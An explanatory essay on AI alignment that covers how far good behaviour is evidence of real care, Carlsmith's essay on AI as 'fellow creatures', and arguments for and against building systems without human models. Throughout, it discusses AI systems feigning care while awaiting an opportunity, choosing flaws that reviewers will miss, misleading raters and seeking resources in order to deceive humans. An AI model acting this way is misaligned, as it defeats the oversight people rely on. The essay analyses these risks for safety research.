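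Observers can learn little from a system's good behaviour when a system with worse motives would behave almost as well. Suppose a system that cared about its users would help them 99 per cent of the time, and one that was only waiting for an opportunity would help 97 per cent of the time to keep their trust. Each helpful act then favours the hypothesis that the system cares by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02 to 1. A hundred independent helpful acts would favour it by nearly 8 to 1, which is useful evidence. But if both systems helped 99 per cent of the time, observers could not tell them apart even after a million helpful acts.

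The first group's best response is that this objection makes pretence impossible to rule out in anyone, including people, but gives no reason to think it likely. A model that pretended would need a long-term plan, and they saw no sign that the models of the time had one. The sceptics largely accepted this about GPT-4 and didn't think it was scheming. But they also thought it barely counted as an agent, because nobody had trained it to pursue goals over a long period and it was bad at doing so. They thought the real test would come when models were trained to pursue such goals.

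Both sides did agree that language models acquired broad knowledge of the world, including people, before they became capable agents. In an older picture of AI progress, a system would first learn to pursue goals, perhaps in video games and simulated worlds, and learn about people later. By the time it behaved well towards humans, it might already have goals of its own and be behaving well to further those goals. Both sides thought it was probably good news that knowledge came first, because this gives researchers time to study what models know, and to use weaker models to check stronger ones, before the models can act effectively on their own plans.

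AI agents have become much more capable since that exchange. The two incidents of 2026 are evidence against the claim that models do what people want and almost nothing more, at least for models without the usual safeguards. The incidents don't show that the agents had been pretending to care about anyone.

The disagreement is partly about what "caring" adds to reliable behaviour. If a system would help people in every situation, it would make little practical difference whether it also cared about them. Caring matters because no one can test every situation, so people need some reason to expect good behaviour in new ones. A system's understanding of people isn't a sufficient reason. In the off-switch game, for example, a robot learns from a human's decision because its designers gave it the goal of doing what is best for her. A robot with another goal could understand her decision just as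 well and treat it as an obstacle.

### Meeting another mind as more than a threat

All of this treats AI systems mainly as a possible danger to humans. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the danger but regrets how much this view leaves out. He often explains the risk by comparing AI to a second intelligent species more powerful than humans, an argument he admits is far from airtight. But he thinks meeting a new kind of mind could also be a reason for wonder and curiosity. He would like people to approach AI systems as possible "fellow creatures", not only as tools or competitors.

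Carlsmith uses two documentaries to explore what this involves. In *My Octopus Teacher*, a diver visits an octopus every day until she reaches out and touches his hand. He is patient and gentle with her, but he has little to fear. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among bears in Alaska and speaks constantly of his love for them. In 2003, a bear kills him and his girlfriend. The film's director, Werner Herzog, looks at footage of a bear's face and sees only the indifference of nature, without kinship or understanding.

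Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they didn't see him as one. Recognising a mind in something else doesn't ensure that it will recognise yours, or that it will be kind if it does. Something can also be dangerous without being an empty machine. Carlsmith complains that talk of paperclip-makers encourages people to imagine being killed by a kind of factory, when an AI that killed people might conceivably be conscious. Enemy soldiers also have fears and anxious mothers, but that doesn't mean one should never fight them.

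Some readers object that AI systems are not alien in the way an octopus is, because they learn from human language. Carlsmith's partial answer is that AI systems may seem more human than they are, both because people train them to seem human and because they may have incentives to do so. Even a thoroughly human-like system could be dangerous, as humans often are.

He expects that sufficiently advanced AI systems, unlike Treadwell's bears, will understand the people they deal with, perhaps better than those people's friends or therapists do. Herzog explained the bear's cruelty by supposing that it had no idea who was in front of it, but someone facing such a system could not explain its cruelty that way.

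## Arguments for and against building systems that do not model humans

A system that understood people very well could comfort them or exploit them. Some researchers have therefore suggested building powerful systems that know as little as possible about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019).

People find it hard to write down everything they want, so most proposals for safe AI, such as assistance games, have the system learn it from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant gave six reasons to be cautious about this and also listed the difficulties of avoiding it. They didn't consider their arguments decisive, but they wanted more engineers to try building safe systems without human models, because almost nobody was doing so.

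### Checking the work of a system that knows its checkers

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design public transport for a new city. They don't fully trust it, so they first run it on data about invented cities, some of them very strange. The designs look sensible, and the system supports them with arguments and measurements. The engineers then have to decide whether to use it for the real city.

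Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system models people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve of after a limited look. A system that can predict approval could get it with a good design or with a bad one whose flaws the reviewers will miss. A system that knows only about trains and tunnels can't deliberately choose flaws that reviewers will miss.

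Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say 60 per cent of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones:

P(good | approved) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93

Reviewers might approve 60 per cent of the system's bad designs if it knows what they overlook. The probability that an approved design is good then falls to 0.70, even though the reviewers are just as careful and the system produces just as many good designs. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, and whose high mark is therefore weaker evidence of what she knows.

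Later experiments give the argument some support, since researchers have found that training language models on human feedback can teach them to mislead people. But the audit would not be completely independent even if the system knew nothing about humans. If engineers keep adjusting the system until its designs look right, they may select designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it operates only when the engineers make a change, not throughout the system's search for a design. A system can also try to get round a check that involves no human judgement, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

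Ignorance of humans would also limit the AI in this example, because planning a transport system requires knowing when people travel and how far they will walk to a station. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard even to specify such a task without modelling the people it is for.

### Bugs and threats

Engineers who know how to build a safe system might still make a mistake in the code. If the system has a model of what people value, the mistake could cause it to use that model to harm them. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the system's objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but a system meant to satisfy people would pursue whatever they most dislike.

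A small-scale version of this happened the same year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that reversed the sign of the reward while a model was being trained on people's ratings of its writing. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also reversed a penalty meant to keep the writing close to natural language, so the model still wrote fluently. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, which the reversed reward favored, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

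Kumar and Garrabrant claim that human models make the worst outcomes more likely, not that they make bugs more common. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned a similar argument in a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page about restricting how an AI models minds. He found it hard to imagine a system that people could more or less control until it started thinking about humans. He thought that if this were enough to make the system dangerous, something would already be deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reply if the system has bad goals, but a weaker one if the problem is a reversed sign, which can be a tiny mistake in an otherwise sound design.

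Knowledge of human values could also attract blackmailers. If a system cared about people, a blackmailer could demand its computers by threatening to hurt people. A system that cared only about proving theorems would have no reason to give in. But the blackmailer could still make the same threat to the engineers, who do care about people.

### Manipulation and oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a small change is enough to turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. For example, self-driving cars could use the same model of a driver to be polite or pushy.

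In a 2021 debate about the proposal, its defender further argued that better tools might let researchers tell from a network's activations whether it is modelling physics or people. It would be much harder to tell whether it is modelling a person in order to help or mislead them, since the model of the person could be the same in both cases. If a system had no need to model people, researchers could treat any sign that it was doing so as a warning.

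The main objection to avoiding human models is that it may mean giving up a valuable kind of oversight. Suppose engineers oversee a system that designs bridges. If they only test whether the bridges stand up, their feedback reveals little about them. They could also read the system's reasoning and mark each step as sound, careless or deceptive. This might catch a dangerous plan before the system acts on it, but it would also teach the system how the engineers think and what they fail to notice.

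The critic in the debate had first argued that a system's task matters more than the source of its feedback. A system that sells things has to model customers however people train it, but a physics system doesn't. He then accepted that commenting on a physics system's reasoning could greatly increase what it learns about people, perhaps tenfold, though he said he had made up the figure. For a marketing system, he thought the increase might be about 1 per cent.

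A system that gets no feedback on its reasoning would have to discover for itself how to reason, and might do so in ways that people can't follow. Neither the defender nor the critic expected the approach without human models to work. The defender still concluded that researchers should study both approaches, because the risks are different and few people were working on systems without human models. The critic thought an approach that relied on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as one without human models.

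The critic also doubted that keeping a system ignorant of humans would protect people for long. He mostly accepted that it could make a system safer if the system was somewhat more intelligent than humans. But a far more intelligent system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then discover humans and quickly work out how to deceive them.

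### People and agents inside the model

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a moral patient. If a system predicted how a courier would take bad news by running a thousand simulations detailed enough to feel distress, it would make a thousand beings suffer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime".

Nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be for this to happen. Arbital discusses a possible safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that a computation passes only if it is definitely not a person. The test would have to reject every computation that might be a person but pass enough harmless ones for the system to work.

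This is a reason to avoid very detailed simulations, but it doesn't rule out cruder models of humans. The planners for self-driving cars, for example, left out almost everything that might make a driver matter morally. The "behaviorist genie" that gives the Arbital page its name is a compromise of this kind, an AI that carries out orders and may use only an approved class of models of minds. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

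A restriction on modelling humans would be hard to enforce. The system would have to recognise when it was modelling people even indirectly, as in a forecast of a city's electricity use, which depends on when people get up. Human supervisors could approve each new subject, but if the system proposed one every second, they would have 86,400 to check each day.

Modelling people could also create unintended agents. The best program for predicting what a goal-directed person will do might itself pursue goals, and those might not be the goals its designers wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger agrees that modelling agents makes a system more likely to become one, but he points out that a system that reasons only about science could still build another that reasons about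 the outside world. A system can also learn about minds without humans, as ToMnet did when it learned to predict agents with false beliefs from simulations alone.

### Whether such a system would be useful

The most common objection is that a system without human models couldn't do much of what people want from AI, because it would lack information about what they want. Each bit of this information halves the number of behaviours the system has to choose between, so 20 bits are enough to pick out one behaviour from about a million (2²⁰). A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" provides only a few bits. It might rule out many disasters, but it would give the system little information about what to do instead.

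One argument against building systems that do not model humans is that the most useful systems will be those with the most information about what people want, and a system with that information has a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant list several safety methods that don't depend on human models, such as limiting side effects and making a system safe to interrupt. Critics reply that these methods only make a system safer, and that it would still need to model people to be useful.

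Kumar and Garrabrant recognised much of this problem, noting that when people write down an exact goal, they usually leave out something they care about. If engineers told the transport system only to minimise journey times, for instance, it might close every station where elderly passengers take a long time to board. The engineers could try to make each vague task exact, but that is much easier for proving a theorem than for running a city's transport. Copying some aspects of human thought might also be the best way to make a system good at certain tasks, and this could give the system information about human preferences.

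Hubinger describes a version of the proposal called STEM AI. Researchers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use inspection tools to check that it didn't model anything else. He thinks this could bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major diseases. But the system couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that requires modeling humans. The technology it produced might even make dangerous AI easier to build. Hubinger suggests it could work on technologies that might help with safety, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, though he is unsure whether that is possible or would help.

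Competition makes the problem worse. A developer whose system knew only mathematics would get plenty of proofs, but couldn't use them to stop another developer from building a more capable and more dangerous system that modeled people. Christiano wrote in his Arbital comment that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if they were very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed.

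### Keeping a system unaware of humans

A system that didn't know humans existed would have no reason to trick them. Finding and disabling the part of a system that predicts people might prevent manipulation. But a system that can teach itself new skills could relearn how to predict people, and would have a reason to, because this skill helps with almost any goal.

The other way is to keep information about humans out of the system's training, but even highly abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who set them. A system that could examine its own design might guess that someone had built it. Putting it in a simulated world might not prevent this either, since some humans spend a lot of time wondering whether they live in a simulation, despite having no direct evidence of it.

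Removing every mention of people from human writing would leave many clues about them. The explanations in a physics textbook, for example, would still show what its readers were likely to find difficult. A few clues might do no harm, but safety that depends on keeping certain facts from a system becomes less reliable as the system gets better at working them out.

It is also hard to check what information a system has learned. Researchers could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first network's activations, and train the first until the second failed. However, the second network might learn the facts from its own training and answer correctly even if the first had learned none of them. Giving the second network less training or computing power would reduce this problem, but the first might then encode the facts in a way the second couldn't read.

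### What remains possible after training on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system trained in a virtual world generated by a program would be much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading models learn from human text, and developers then tune them on human approval. *Thoughts on Human Models* warned against relying on this kind of training, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* described learning from people's preferences as important for both safety and capability.

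It is therefore too late to keep these models unaware of humans. Developers might still filter out particular facts, such as how they will test the models, but the models could still reason about people. Kumar and Garrabrant saw the decision as close to all or nothing, and thought developers should model humans either very well or not at all. Developers of general assistants have chosen to model humans, so the argument for independent audits is now mainly a reason to find checks that don't depend on human approval.

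*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a system that would allow such a check. Its "Engineer AI" would only design devices, such as computer programs, and provide a theory for each that could be used to prove the device safe enough. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and ordinary software can do it, so the system couldn't get a faulty proof accepted by being persuasive.

Even this system would need some model of its user. The proposal includes a representation of "common ground", meaning what the system and the user both understand, so that they can discuss what the device should do. A proof could show that the device meets the stated requirements, but not that those requirements are what the user needs. If the system understood the user well enough, it might still persuade them to accept the wrong requirements.

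*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes removing a system's goals instead of its knowledge of people. The proposed system, called "Scientist AI", would learn about the world and answer questions by estimating probabilities. If someone asked whether a courier would accept $20 for an errand, it would estimate the probability as accurately as it could, without trying to influence her decision. The person who asked could still use the answer to pay her as little as possible. Both proposals are research plans and don't yet show that such systems would work.

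Avoiding human models is most practical for narrow scientific tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't need a model of what chemists want or believe. The critic in the 2021 debate also favoured directing AI towards subjects such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. Scientific work often allows an independent audit too, since a chemist who doubts a predicted shape can make the protein and measure it.
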